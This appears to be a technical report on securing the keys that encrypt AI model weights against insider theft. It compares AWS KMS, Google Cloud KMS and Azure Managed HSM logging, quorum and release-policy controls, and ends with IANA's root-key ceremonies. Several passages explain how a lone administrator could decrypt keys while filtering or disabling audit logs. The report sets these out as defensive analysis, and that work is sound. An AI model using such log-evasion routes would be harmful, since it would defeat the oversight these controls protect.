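To keep these records long-term, a customer creates a trail, which copies log entries into a storage bucket. KMS can produce a great many entries, and each extra copy adds to the bill, so AWS lets customers exclude KMS events from a trail. The setting applies to all KMS events, so a customer can't exclude only one key's routine decryptions.

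AWS warns that excluding KMS events from a trail "can obscure actions that use your KMS keys" and advises caution about who gets permission to do it. If Nadia has that permission and is also the key administrator, she can keep her own decryption out of the trail. Turning KMS logging back on later doesn't recover the missing entries. CloudTrail does log the change to the setting, so a reviewer who finds no KMS events can look for that change.

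A trail can also omit decryption even when KMS events are switched on. CloudTrail divides events into "read" events, which change nothing, and "write" events, which may change something. AWS's *Logging management events* lists encryption, decryption and the generation of data keys as read events. These three operations typically make up more than 99 per cent of KMS events, and AWS describes how to save money by recording only write events. A trail set up this way still shows when someone disables or deletes a key, but not when someone decrypts with it. An auditor who checks only that KMS events are included could easily miss that decryption is left out.

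An administrator with enough rights can also stop the trail, delete it, or remove files from its bucket, so relying on the trail requires trusting the people who control its settings and storage.

### The 90-day event history

These settings don't affect CloudTrail's event history, where AWS keeps a separate copy of the last 90 days of management events, including KMS operations. Customers can't exclude KMS events from it, so if Nadia filtered the trail and decrypted the weights, the decryption would still appear there.

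This guarantee is useful, and neither Luna nor nShield offers anything like it by default. The answer to the second of the four questions, whether one person can suppress the record, is no for the event history, at least for 90 days.

The event history is useful only if someone reads it. It raises no alarm, and an administrator who controls permissions in the account where the event took place may be able to keep colleagues from viewing it. Entries last 90 days, and after that only the events saved through a trail remain. If Nadia filtered the trail in January and nobody looked until May, the evidence of the decryption itself would be gone. If someone other than Nadia compared the event history with the trail every week, they would see that the decryption was missing from the trail before it expired from the event history.

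Since 23 April 2026, KMS in most AWS regions has also kept its own record of each key's last successful operation. AWS says customers don't have to turn this on. The record includes the time, the type of operation and the identifier of the matching CloudTrail event, but not the caller's identity. According to AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage*, it covers only the latest use, so the next legitimate request replaces it.

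The note of a key's last use is most helpful for an archived model, because for a model serving the public, the next server start would soon overwrite it. If nobody should have opened the archived files since June and the key was last used on a Sunday in September, something is wrong. A reviewer can also look up the event's identifier in the trail's files, and if it isn't there, the trail is incomplete. A key copied to several AWS regions needs a check in each one, because every copy has its own note and key policy.

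### Keeping the log in another account

AWS recommends that customers use multiple accounts and manage them as one organisation. The management account creates and governs the others, called member accounts. This structure lets a company keep the weight key and the log in separate accounts, so that the administrators of each have no power over the other.

The management account can create an organisation trail, which records events in every member account, or delegate that job to a member account. Administrators of other member accounts can see the trail but can't change or delete it. If Nadia has rights only in the account that holds the weight key, she can no longer filter KMS events out of this trail, although she may still control any separate trail her account owns.

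The trail should deliver its files to a log archive account, a member account with no other purpose. The bucket that stores them can use Object Lock, AWS's form of write-once storage. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can do both. Sharp's change to the log retention settings at Ubiquiti would not have removed files locked in compliance mode.

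Write-once storage protects only files that have already arrived. An archive administrator could still change the bucket's rules to block new files, and whoever controls the organisation trail could stop the trail. Either action should trigger an alarm. The archive also needs its own encryption key. If a key in Nadia's account encrypts the log files, she could disable that key and leave the auditors unable to open the files.

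Separate accounts also limit who can change the key policy. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, KMS accepts a policy change only from the account that owns the key. A dishonest auditor in the archive account would have to get into the key account before changing the policy.

### Organisation policies

A company can stop Nadia from making herself a key user by attaching a service control policy, which limits what users and roles in member accounts may do but grants no permissions. A prohibition in this policy can make $D$ true in the formula above, which overrides anything Nadia writes into the key policy. According to the expert's forum answer, the service control policy applies even to the root user.

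For a weight key, the policy could forbid four kinds of action in the key account:

- replacing the key policy;
- issuing grants, except those that AWS services need for their own work;
- changing who can take on the server's role, or what that role may do;
- stopping or altering any trail in the account.

The prohibition on changing the server's role is easy to overlook. If the key policy admits only that role but Nadia can add herself to the list of people who may use it, she can decrypt without changing that policy. The log entry would record the server's role as the caller, and a reviewer would have to check the session's details to see that a person had used it.

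If legitimate changes are rare, the company can apply the prohibition to everyone and lift it only for a planned change. An administrator in the management account lifts the prohibition, Nadia edits the key policy while a colleague checks the new text, and the administrator then restores the prohibition. This works as dual control as long as that administrator can't also edit the key policy.

A service control policy applies only to callers in the company's own organisation, so it won't stop users in an outside account that a key policy already admits. To restrict outside access to its keys, the company can use another type of AWS policy, the resource control policy.

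Service control policies don't restrict users in an AWS organization's management account, and that account's administrators can edit or remove the policies that restrict everyone else. AWS therefore advises customers to keep ordinary work out of the management account, and a company should not store the decryption keys for model weights there.

### Alarms on policy and logging changes

A company can set alarms for actions it can't forbid outright. The most urgent alarms are for new grants and for changes to the key policy, the server's role, any trail or the organisation's policies. The alarms should run outside the key account and alert people who can't make these changes themselves.

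Under the rule on detection.fyi, reviewers first identify the key, then look for newly added users or outside accounts in its policy, find out which data the key protects, and check what those users or accounts did next. If nobody approved the change, reviewers restore the earlier policy. For a weight key, they should also assume that someone has the data key, because restoring the policy doesn't take it back.

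Alarms that depend on CloudTrail's log files are usually too slow to prevent the release, because Nadia could decrypt the data key within a minute of changing the key policy. Where the company can tolerate a prohibition in an organisation policy, that is therefore better than an alarm.

### Multi-party approval does not cover KMS

AWS has a built-in service called multi-party approval, which holds a request for a protected operation until enough members of an approval team agree, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. It would be a natural way to control changes to the policy of a key that decrypts model weights, but AWS decides which operations the service can protect.

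AWS (2025) integrated the service with AWS Backup, where a team can approve access to specially isolated backups. On 30 April 2026, AWS (2026) extended it to Payment Cryptography, which handles card payments. A customer can now require at least two people to approve the import of a root certificate, which Payment Cryptography uses to decide whether to trust other keys. The requirement applies even if the requester already has IAM permission to import the certificate.

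AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists supported operations for only those two services, with four for backup and three for payments, including the April addition. It lists no KMS operations, so a company can't use Multi-party approval to require two approvals for decryption, a policy change or a grant. It lists no CloudTrail operations either. The signed approvals in CloudHSM cover changes to that cluster's own users and keys, not changes to a KMS key policy.

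AWS also had to fix a weakness in the approval process. Approvers log in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login service, and an administrator of that service could reset an approver's credentials and vote in the approver's place. Since February 2026, an approver must also enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, according to AWS (2026). The code expires after 10 minutes and allows three attempts. The change is sensible, but it would help little if the same administrator could also read the approvers' email.

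For KMS, a company has to build the two-person rule itself. A common approach is to keep the key policy as a file in a code repository, require a second engineer to approve each edit, and let only an automated program apply the approved version. The organisation policy then forbids changes by anyone except that program. Whoever administers the repository or the program now controls the key policy, so those people need the same restrictions Nadia had.

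### A key policy that nobody can edit

Another approach is to remove everyone's right to change the policy. The company writes a key policy that lets the server's role decrypt but omits the account-access statement and every permission to edit the policy or issue a grant. Neither Nadia nor the root user could then make themselves a key user through KMS.

By default, KMS rejects a new key policy if the person submitting it would lose the right to change it again, because companies are more likely to give up that right by accident than on purpose. A customer can skip this "lockout safety check", but AWS advises doing so only when the customer intends to give up that right.

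If the key policy is fixed and an employee deletes the server's role, no server can load the model. A fixed key policy also doesn't prevent changes to the role's own rules, so an account administrator who can take on that role can still decrypt the model unless an organisation policy stops them.

According to AWS's *Change a key policy*, customers can't change the policies of "AWS managed keys", which AWS services create on their behalf. These policies typically let anyone in the account with access to the service use the key through it. To set stricter rules for a key that protects model weights, a developer needs a customer managed key, whose policy it writes itself.

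AWS is also an exception to the requirement that nobody can edit the policy. If a key becomes unmanageable, AWS tells customers to contact AWS Support to regain access. This helps after an accident, but it gives a dishonest administrator another possible route to the key.

AWS's *Default key policy* doesn't explain how Support verifies such a request. The available accounts come from answers on AWS's customer forum. One, *unable to delete kms customer managed key cmk*, mentions extra steps to keep people from using recovery to bypass security, including creating an IAM user whose name contains the key's identifier. Another, *Unable to remove the KMS KEY. Need helps*, describes a phone call in which the customer has to repeat a PIN that Support provided earlier. Both steps may confirm that the requester controls the account. Neither appears to require a second person at the customer's company,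 although Support may make checks that the answers don't mention.

A company should therefore treat recovery through Support as a key release that needs more than one person's approval. It can limit who may open support cases, assign the account's contact phone and email to people who don't administer the key, and tell its AWS representative in writing that two named officers must confirm any recovery. The company should check whether AWS would honour that instruction before relying on it. An alarm on new users in the key account would add some warning, since the recovery described on the forum involves creating a user.

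AWS also offers support permits, which let a customer authorise an action requested by AWS Support by signing with the customer's own KMS key. AWS logs each signature in CloudTrail, and the customer can withdraw the permission to sign. AWS's description of the signing key doesn't establish that permits cover the recovery of a key policy. If they do, the company could give the signing key to a separate team, so that recovery would require that team's agreement.

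A key policy can also require that requests come from an attested enclave, which is an isolated environment that proves what software it is running. But anyone who can edit the policy can remove that requirement.

### Three ways to divide the work

The table compares three layouts for a developer that keeps its weight key in KMS. In the single-administrator layout, one person has full rights in the only account. In the separate-roles layout, the key, the log and the users are all in one account, but different people administer each. The separate-accounts layout puts the key, the log archive and the organisation's policies in three accounts with different staff. It also forbids changes to the key policy and the server's role, and locks the log files in compliance mode.

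| Question | One administrator | Separate roles in one account | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person release the key? | Yes | Yes. A key user can do it directly. A key administrator or account administrator may have to change a permission first. | Yes. A person or program with the server's role can do it, and so can a management account administrator who gets into the key account. |
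| Can that person suppress the record? | In the trail, yes. In the event history, no. | The account administrator can suppress it in the trail. A key user or key administrator can't. | Nobody limited to the key account can. A management account administrator can stop the trail but can't delete locked files. |
| Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval? | KMS asks for no approval, but yes | The account administrator can | The management account administrator can |
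| Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time? | Only if someone else watches the event history | Yes for a key user or key administrator, if someone reads the trail at once. For the account administrator, only the event history is left. | Yes for staff in the key account, if the archive's alarms reach someone at once. A management account administrator might stop the trail first. |
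| Who can still act alone and unseen? | The administrator | The account administrator, or anyone with the root user's credentials | A management account administrator, unless the company requires a second person |

Separating the roles mainly protects the company from its key and log administrators. It offers much less protection from the account administrator, who is in the same position as Tova in the opening example. A small company might reasonably accept that risk for a while, but it shouldn't claim that duties are separated among all its staff.

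Even when the key and the log are in separate accounts, an administrator of the organisation's management account can often control both. When a company creates a member account through its organisation, AWS by default adds a role that gives management account administrators full control of it. Deleting that role from the key account removes their simplest way in, but they can often give themselves new access through IAM Identity Center, and they can remove any organisation policy that blocks them.

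The separate-accounts layout helps because very few people need the management account, and they need it rarely. A company can give one person the account's root password and another the login device, allow no permanent administrators, and have every login page someone on call. For the member accounts, AWS recommends removing the root user's credentials, which leaves fewer passwords to steal.

An outside recipient for the alarms would also help if a management account administrator stopped the organisation trail at night. The recipient needs the phone number of someone who has the authority to lock the administrator out and can do so without the administrator's help.

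## Google Cloud KMS and Azure Managed HSM: logging defaults and release rules that cannot be changed

On AWS, an administrator can keep a decryption out of a trail but not out of the 90-day event history. Google's and Microsoft's key services log less by default. Google's Cloud KMS always logs changes to a key's permissions, but it doesn't log decryption until the customer turns on a second log. Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM saves no audit log for the customer until someone sets one up. Azure does let a developer permanently attach a rule to a key so that the service exports the key only to machines that prove which hardware and software they use. AWS KMS lacks this control, at least in this form.

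### Google's key managers and key users

Google Cloud distinguishes key managers, who create, rotate and delete keys, from key users, who encrypt and decrypt with them. A key manager who can also change a key's permissions can become a key user in one step, as Nadia could on AWS. Google's remedy is a deny policy, which blocks a permission even if one of the account's roles grants it. A developer can use one to deny decryption to all key managers, or to every account except service accounts. Someone outside the key's project should control the deny policy, because it can't restrain anyone who can edit it.

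A project is Google's container for related resources, and its owner has broad rights over everything inside. Google describes two layouts for storing keys, and the choice affects what an owner could steal. With same-project storage, the weight key and the encrypted weights are in one project, so one owner controls both. With a dedicated key project, a central security team manages the keys and has no access to the projects that hold the data. Someone who owns only the key project might obtain the data key, but would still need a copy of the encrypted weights from a project where they have no rights.

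Google recommends the dedicated project for organisations under strict regulation but warns that it is complex to set up. A model developer has few weight keys and a lot to lose, so the effort is probably justified. Google's Autokey feature can also reduce the number of people who grant permissions. It creates keys on request and grants permission to use each key to the service that needs it, not to the person who requested it.

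### Google's log of decryptions is off by default

Cloud KMS records each operation in one of two logs, depending on the type of permission it requires. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes decryption as a data read, so it goes in the Data Access log. Changing who may use a key is an administrative write and goes in the Admin Activity log.

| | Admin Activity log | Data Access log |
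|---|---|---|
| Events that matter for a weight key | Changing a key's permissions; creating, importing or destroying a key version | Encrypting and decrypting; looking up a key's settings or permissions |
| On by default? | Yes | No |
| Can the customer turn it off? | No | Yes |

The defaults in the table come from Datadog's configuration check *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity*, which says the Data Access log is off by default because it can become quite large. Cloudaware, a cloud management company, gives the same defaults. Google usually keeps Admin Activity entries for 400 days, but a developer should confirm the current figure.

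Fugue's *IAM default audit log config should include 'DATA_READ' and 'DATA_WRITE' log types* shows that the Data Access log is configured in the project's IAM policy, the same document that gives people their roles. Anyone who can edit that policy can therefore both grant the right to decrypt and decide whether Google logs decryption. The policy can also exempt particular accounts from logging, though the compliance firm iCompaas recommends exempting no users.

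With the default settings, if Pavel gave himself permission to decrypt and then used it, Google would log the new permission but not the decryption. If the company had turned on the Data Access log, Pavel could turn it off or exempt his own account before decrypting. That change should appear in the Admin Activity log, which he can't disable, but the decryption would not be logged. If Pavel's role already let him decrypt, he wouldn't need to change any permissions, and by default neither log would record what he did.

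The company should turn on the Data Access log for Cloud KMS, without exemptions. The volume should be manageable, since servers seldom use a weight key. The company should turn the log on for the whole organisation, where a project owner has no rights, and then test whether a project's own setting can weaken it. Someone other than Pavel should receive an alarm whenever a key gains a user or the logging settings change. The company also needs to copy both logs to a project that he doesn't administer, for the same reason that an AWS customer needs a separate log account.

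### A quorum for Google's HSM, but not for its keys

Google also rents dedicated HSM capacity to individual customers. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a cluster in which each administrator has a private control key, created outside Google Cloud, so Google never has it. One administrator proposes an operation, the required number of administrators approve it by signing challenges with their control keys, and someone with permission to execute the proposal runs it. A proposal expires after 24 hours.

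Google Cloud lists seven operations that work this way.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Register control keys | Sets up the first quorum. Every member must sign. |
| Add a quorum member | Lets a new control key count towards approval. The new member must sign as well as the existing quorum. |
| Remove a quorum member | Stops a control key from counting |
| Refresh | Keeps the HSM running for another 120 days |
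| Disable | Makes every key in the HSM unusable and revokes Google's access |
| Enable | Reverses a disable |
| Delete | Permanently destroys every key in the HSM |

None of the seven uses a key or changes who may use one. Google says that creating a key needs no quorum and that keys, once created, work like any others in Cloud KMS. Google Cloud promotes the quorum as "preventing any single individual from making unauthorized changes", which is true of changes to the HSM itself. Pavel could still add himself to the weight key's users without a colleague's signature.

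The quorum is well designed for the operations it covers. Each proposal concerns one operation, so approvers can check what they are signing, whereas a CloudHSM token covers a group of operations. An administrator of the Google project could grant himself the roles for proposing, approving and executing, but he couldn't produce his colleagues' signatures. Google can't restore access if the members lose too many control keys, so a dishonest administrator can't get around the quorum by asking Google for help.

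According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*, a quorum needs at least three members and two approvals, and the customer can never change the number of approvals. The HSM counts control keys, not people, and one person can upload all the signatures. Google recommends registering at least one spare control key. If two approvals are enough, a member who can also access the spare key can approve proposals alone. A developer should require at least one more approval than the number of control keys any one person could obtain.

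Disabling the HSM takes 15 to 30 minutes after approval, which is too slow to stop a theft in progress. Removing the thief's permission to use the key would be quicker and needs no quorum.

### Azure separates the HSM from its keys

Managed HSM gives each Azure customer its own group of HSMs, governed by two permission systems. Azure's general permission system controls the group as a resource, including creating, moving and deleting it. A second system, enforced by the HSMs themselves, controls the group's keys and internal roles. Permission in the first system doesn't grant permission in the second, so someone who administers the company's whole Azure subscription can delete the group but can't decrypt with its keys or give themselves a role inside it.

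This is a better starting point than the default key policy on AWS, which usually lets an account administrator decrypt immediately. But some of the HSM's roles can assign roles. The table is based on Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM*, as of 2024. Exporting a key means sending it, encrypted, to a machine after attestation has shown what software the machine is running.

| Role inside the HSM | Can decrypt a data key | Can export a key | Can assign roles |
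|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | No | No | Yes |
| Crypto Officer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy Administrator | No | No | Yes |
| Crypto User | Yes | No | No |
| Crypto Service Encryption User | Yes, by unwrapping it | No | No |
| Crypto Service Release User | No | Yes | No |
| Crypto Auditor | No | No | No |

Azure's role names are misleading for anyone who knows other HSMs. An Azure Crypto Officer can't decrypt, though a Luna Crypto Officer can. The Azure Crypto Auditor can read a key's attributes but, unlike the Luna auditor, has no control over logging.

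Whoever creates the HSM chooses its first administrators. A sole administrator can't decrypt at first, but can assign themselves the Crypto User role. Microsoft Q&A's *Administrator has no key create or view rights in Azure Managed HSM* describes a customer who activated an HSM as its administrator and then couldn't create or import keys. The solution was to add the Crypto User role. The separation between administrators and users therefore mainly ensures that role changes are recorded, and only if someone has turned on logging.

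Both systems check identities through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and Microsoft warns that an Entra Global Administrator can assign the HSM's Administrator role without holding any role in the HSM. Microsoft says this is deliberate and helps with set-up and recovery. A Global Administrator could therefore become the HSM's Administrator and then a Crypto User without anyone's approval.

Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* recommends Privileged Identity Management for the most powerful roles. An administrator then has to request the role and holds it only for a limited time, and the company can require a colleague to approve the request. The approval requirement provides dual control as long as the administrator can't change the approval rules or approve the request from a second account.

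The same guide recommends assigning the Administrator role to a group instead of to named people, so that deleting one person's account doesn't lock everyone out. Anyone who can add members to that group can then create an administrator. The HSM's record of role assignments probably wouldn't show the new administrator, because the role is still assigned to the same group. A reviewer also needs Entra's record of who joined the group.

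### Turning Azure's log on and off

A customer logs activity in a Managed HSM by creating a diagnostic setting that sends the records to a storage account or another destination. Microsoft lists decryption, unwrapping, key export, role changes and failed requests among the logged events. The sample entry gives the time, the caller's identity and the network address. All events belong to one category, so an administrator can't leave out decryption while keeping the rest, as an AWS customer can by recording only write events.

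Microsoft makes log entries available within ten minutes. Copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit link takes about thirteen minutes, so if a thief began copying at the moment of decryption, that delay could leave about three minutes to stop the transfer.

An administrator can stop the log by removing the diagnostic setting, and can delete stored entries if they control the storage account. Microsoft's list of events doesn't mention this removal, but Azure's activity log, a separate record of changes to resources, should show it. A developer can check by removing the setting on a test HSM and seeing which records appear and how long they remain. An alarm for the removal should go to someone who doesn't manage the HSM. A second alarm should sound if the HSM's records stop arriving.

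In a tutorial on separating duties, Microsoft gives one security team the Administrator role inside the HSM, the right to manage the HSM as a resource, and the job of turning on logging. Separate auditors can read the logs but not manage them. This protects the keys from software developers, who get no rights over the HSM. It does little to restrain a member of the security team, who could assign themselves the Crypto User role and might be able to remove the diagnostic setting that enables logging. For a weight key, the auditors should control both that setting and the storage account that holds the logs, ideally in a subscription where the security team has no rights.

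### The security domain is for recovery

A new Managed HSM can't create keys or assign roles until an administrator downloads its security domain, an encrypted file with the credentials and keys needed to rebuild the HSM elsewhere. The administrator supplies between three and ten public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to decrypt the file. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that the HSM uses Shamir's secret sharing to implement this threshold.

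This quorum is required only for recovery. Leila can assign a role and a Crypto User can decrypt without it. A company could therefore describe its HSM as having a three-person quorum and still let one administrator take the weights.

Microsoft warns that someone who gathers a quorum of the private keys, the security domain file and a backup could recreate the HSM under their own control and use its keys there. The original HSM's log would record the backup but none of the later decryptions. Microsoft therefore advises against giving one person physical access to all the quorum's keys, and recommends storing them offline in safes at different locations.

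The example in Microsoft's *Quickstart* is much less careful. It makes the current user the only administrator, creates three key pairs on that person's computer and sets the quorum to two. It is a demonstration, but an engineer who followed it for a real weight key would alone hold enough keys to meet the quorum. The company would do better to have each holder create a key pair separately and hand over only the public key.

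The Administrator role includes permission to download the security domain. If the HSM allows another download with different public keys, an administrator could use keys that they alone control. A developer should test whether the HSM allows this before putting a weight key in it. They should also set an alarm on every download, as Microsoft suggests in its deployment guide.

If a company loses its security domain or suspects that someone else has it, Microsoft advises setting up a new HSM with a new domain and re-encrypting the data with keys in the new HSM. With envelope encryption, a developer could re-encrypt only the data key instead of the weight files, if nobody had already used the old domain to read the data key.

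### How attested key release works

Assigning roles carefully doesn't solve the problem of a public model, whose servers have to obtain the key at any hour without a person's approval. Azure's attested key release replaces the approver with an automatic check of the machine. Microsoft describes the procedure for a confidential virtual machine, which runs on a processor that protects its memory from the rest of the host computer:

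1. The server's processor produces a signed report on the hardware and the state of the machine.
2. The server sends the report to an attestation service, together with a public key whose private half stays protected inside the machine.
3. The attestation service checks the report and returns a signed token. The token contains the public key and a list of facts about the machine, known as claims.
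4. The server logs in to the key service with its own identity and presents the token.
5. The key service checks that this identity may export the key, then compares the token with the key's release policy.
6. If both checks succeed, the service encrypts the weight key under the server's public key and returns it. The server decrypts it and can then decrypt the data key.

A release policy can have several alternatives, each with an attestation service and a list of required claims. The rule is:

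$$\text{released} = R \land \big(P_1 \lor P_2 \lor \dots \lor P_n\big), \qquad P_j = A_j \land c_{j1} \land \dots \land c_{jm}$$

Here $R$ means that the caller has permission to export the key, and $P_j$ is one alternative in the policy. $A_j$ means that the right attestation service signed the token, and each $c$ means that one claim has exactly the required value. A token has to satisfy only one alternative, so a single carelessly written alternative can accept tokens that all the others would reject.

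The sample policy in Microsoft's walkthrough requires two claims, that the machine has a genuine AMD processor of the right type and that it is a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. Neither claim identifies the machine's programs or its owner. Leila could therefore start her own confidential machine, give its identity permission to export the key, and receive the key on a machine where she can run any program. To prevent this, a developer needs claims that identify the approved software. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes an example for Intel's enclaves that requires a particular software signer.

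A token is valid for eight hours. A stolen token is of little use because the service encrypts the weight key for the machine whose public key is in the token. But if someone tampers with a machine after it passes the check, its token remains valid for the rest of the eight hours.

In ordinary decryption, as in the AWS example, the weight key stays in the HSM and the server receives one data key. A disadvantage of key release is that the server receives the weight key itself and can decrypt every data key encrypted under it without another request. A developer should therefore use a separate weight key for each model.

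### Making the release policy immutable

An administrator who can edit the release policy can remove its requirements, as with an AWS key policy. Azure lets a developer prevent this by marking the policy as immutable. Nobody can change the policy after that, according to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, a copy of the reference for Microsoft's programming library. Microsoft's *az keyvault key* lists the option among the settings for creating a key. The policy in Microsoft's walkthrough is not immutable, so an administrator may be able to edit a policy copied from it.

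An immutable policy fixes the conditions for exporting the key, but an administrator can still reach the weights in several other ways, and each needs its own control.

| What an administrator might still do | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Take the Crypto User role and have the HSM decrypt the data key, with no check of the machine | Create the key without permission for ordinary decryption or unwrapping, and require approval for role changes |
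| Log in to an approved server and copy the key or the weights | Approve only software that gives staff no way to log in |
| Publish altered software that the policy accepts | Have different people review and sign the software |
| Change a private attestation service so that it approves the wrong machine | Use Microsoft's shared service, or have other staff run the private one |
| Create a new version of the key with a weaker policy, then wait for the company to encrypt its next model under that version | Require a second person to check the key version and its policy before each new model |

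The first of these is easy to miss because the sample key in Microsoft's walkthrough permits encryption and decryption as well as export. Even with a perfect release policy, a Crypto User could use that key to decrypt $E$. Creating the key without the decrypt permission helps, but a Crypto User can also modify keys and might be able to add the permission back. A developer should test whether this is possible, and should not give any person the Crypto User role on the weight key.

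The attestation service needs as much protection as the HSM. If Leila administers a private attestation service named in the policy, she may be able to make it sign false claims, which the HSM would accept. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* lists a read-only role for attestation services, which lets an auditor inspect a service but not change it.

### What happens when the software needs an update

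An immutable policy that names one exact version of the software can make updates difficult. If the policy accepts only version 1 of the program that loads the model, then version 2, which contains a security fix, can't obtain the key. The developer has to create a second weight key with a policy for version 2 and re-encrypt the data key under it. This takes little compute, but the data key must first be decrypted with the old weight key, which only version 1 can obtain.

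Version 1 would therefore need, from the start, a function that re-encrypts the data key under a new weight key. An administrator could use that function to steal the weights by directing it to a key of their own, so it should require signatures from several people. A simpler solution is to keep another copy of the data key offline, encrypted under a key that needs a quorum of cardholders, and bring the cardholders together for each update. If the developer does neither, it could be unable to update the software or, if version 1 stops working, unable to open the files at all.

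If version 1 had a flaw that exposed the key, a dishonest administrator could start version 1 again after the update, pass the check and exploit the flaw. The developer has to delete the old weight key to prevent this. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, and a feature called purge protection stops anyone from destroying them sooner. That feature guards against sabotage, but it also gives a Crypto Officer more time to recover the old key.

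A policy that checks the software's signer avoids most of this work, since any version with the right signature matches. The signing key then becomes almost as sensitive as the weight key, because whoever can use it can approve a program that copies the weights. The policy would also keep accepting old, flawed versions. Microsoft's policies can test only whether a claim equals a given value, so a developer can't require "version 2 or later".

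If a model's server software changes every week, naming the signer in the release rule is probably the only practical choice, with two people required to approve each signature. Naming an exact version suits a small program that seldom changes and only obtains the key and decrypts the weights.

### Default and hardened settings compared

By default on Google Cloud, one person owns the project that holds both the key and the weights, and the Data Access log is off. The hardened arrangement uses a dedicated key project, a deny policy, and organisation-wide logging that a project owner can't weaken. By default on Azure, there is one administrator and no diagnostic setting. The hardened arrangement has an immutable release policy that checks the software, no ordinary decryption with the weight key, approval for role changes, and logs under separate control.

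| Question | Google, default | Google, hardened | Azure, default | Azure, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person release the key? | Yes | Only by taking over the server's service account or lifting the deny policy | Yes, after assigning themselves a role | Only by getting into an approved server, or altering the software or attestation service |
| Can that person suppress the record? | Google doesn't log decryption. The owner can't suppress the log of permission changes. | Not from inside the key project | The HSM saves no log to suppress | Not without rights over the log's subscription |
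| Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval? | No approval is missing | Cloud KMS asks for none. An organisation administrator could change the rules alone. | No approval is missing | A Global Administrator might |
| Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time? | Only of any permission change, and only if someone else has an alarm on it | Yes, if the alarms reach someone at once | Not from the HSM | Yes, on the same condition |

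Neither service logs decryptions by default, so one administrator on either could decrypt the weights without leaving a record of it. Google's default is slightly safer if the administrator first has to change a permission, because Google always logs that change.

Even in the hardened arrangements, a few top-level administrators can undo the restrictions. On Azure these are the Entra Global Administrators, who need the same restrictions as administrators of an AWS management account. However, they cannot edit an immutable release policy, which is the main advantage of such a policy over AWS organisation policies.

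A hardened Azure Managed HSM is the better fit for a public model because it can check every server automatically. For an archived model, neither service's quorum helps much, because neither quorum covers decryption. A developer would get more protection from an HSM that needs several cards to load the key, or from CloudHSM with a quorum on unwrapping.

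## The DNS root key and the NSA: how quorum rules work in practice

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Digital signatures protect its entries from forgery, and the chain of signatures starts from one private key, the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key in HSMs and publishes the rules on who must be present to use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, introduced a two-person rule after the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed classified files in 2013, and government auditors later checked how well the agency had carried it out. Both cases left a public record of how such rules worked over several years.

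### Seven people to use one key

IANA uses the root key about four times a year, at ceremonies that typically last three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. At each ceremony, IANA signs a set of keys belonging to Verisign, the company that signs the directory itself. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people from four roles to reach an HSM and activate it, and nobody may hold two roles. The staffing figures in the table come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

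| Role | People per facility | What each person controls | Needed to activate an HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | At least 2 | The guard key, without which no deposit box opens | 1 |
| Internal Witness | At least 2 | Entry to the safe room, jointly with the administrator | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | 2 | The combination to the safe that holds the HSMs | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 2 | The combination to the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 |
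| Crypto Officer | 7 | The key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's card | 3 |

The procedure also calls for a second witness and a system administrator at a signing, so at least nine people attend.

IANA's Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who are unaffiliated with IANA, Verisign or IANA's parent body, ICANN. Each officer takes home only the key to a deposit box. Their cards stay in sealed bags at the facility, so a thief who stole an officer's key would still need the guard key and access to two safes and a room that no one may enter alone.

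During the ceremony, three officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lists. The PIN therefore adds no secrecy, and the protection comes from the safes and the people. The policy also requires three officers to stay while the HSM is active, so IANA can't leave its newer Thales Luna HSMs activated after the quorum leaves.

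If the HSMs fail, IANA can restore the key from encrypted backups. For its older HSMs, this requires five of seven other volunteers, who each keep a share of the backup's encryption key in a bank deposit box or similar place. Once a year, they must each prove that they still have their share.

### Who keeps the record

IANA logs and films entry to its secure areas and broadcasts the ceremonies live. For the August 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the signing log and a copy of the signing computer's operating system.

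The Ceremony Administrator holds the guard key and also collects the log from the signing computer and stores the copies, which looks risky. However, a witness supervises the copying, and audit staff, whom IANA bars from taking part in control of the key, check the logs for tampering after each ceremony. If an administrator altered an entry, the film of the ceremony and the three outsiders who attended could contradict it.

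A single administrator therefore can't use the root key, and would struggle to hide an attempt. IANA calls undetected use of the key "completely unacceptable". It can wait until after the ceremony to review the log because it can replace a compromised root key, and it aims to publish an interim one within 48 hours. A developer can't undo the theft of its weights by replacing a key.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

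On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, maintenance staff found a fault that prevented them from opening one of the safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, announced the postponement and mentioned a complete replica facility in Culpeper, Virginia, as a possible alternative. But each facility has its own seven officers, so moving the ceremony to Virginia would have required different officers from those who had flown to California.

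A locksmith had to drill into the safe. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, the manufacturer recommends this method, and the job took two days instead of the planned few hours. IANA worried about losing its quorum, and its slides (2020) include the question of whether staff could finish before the volunteers had to fly home. The ceremony took place on the evening of Saturday 15 February.

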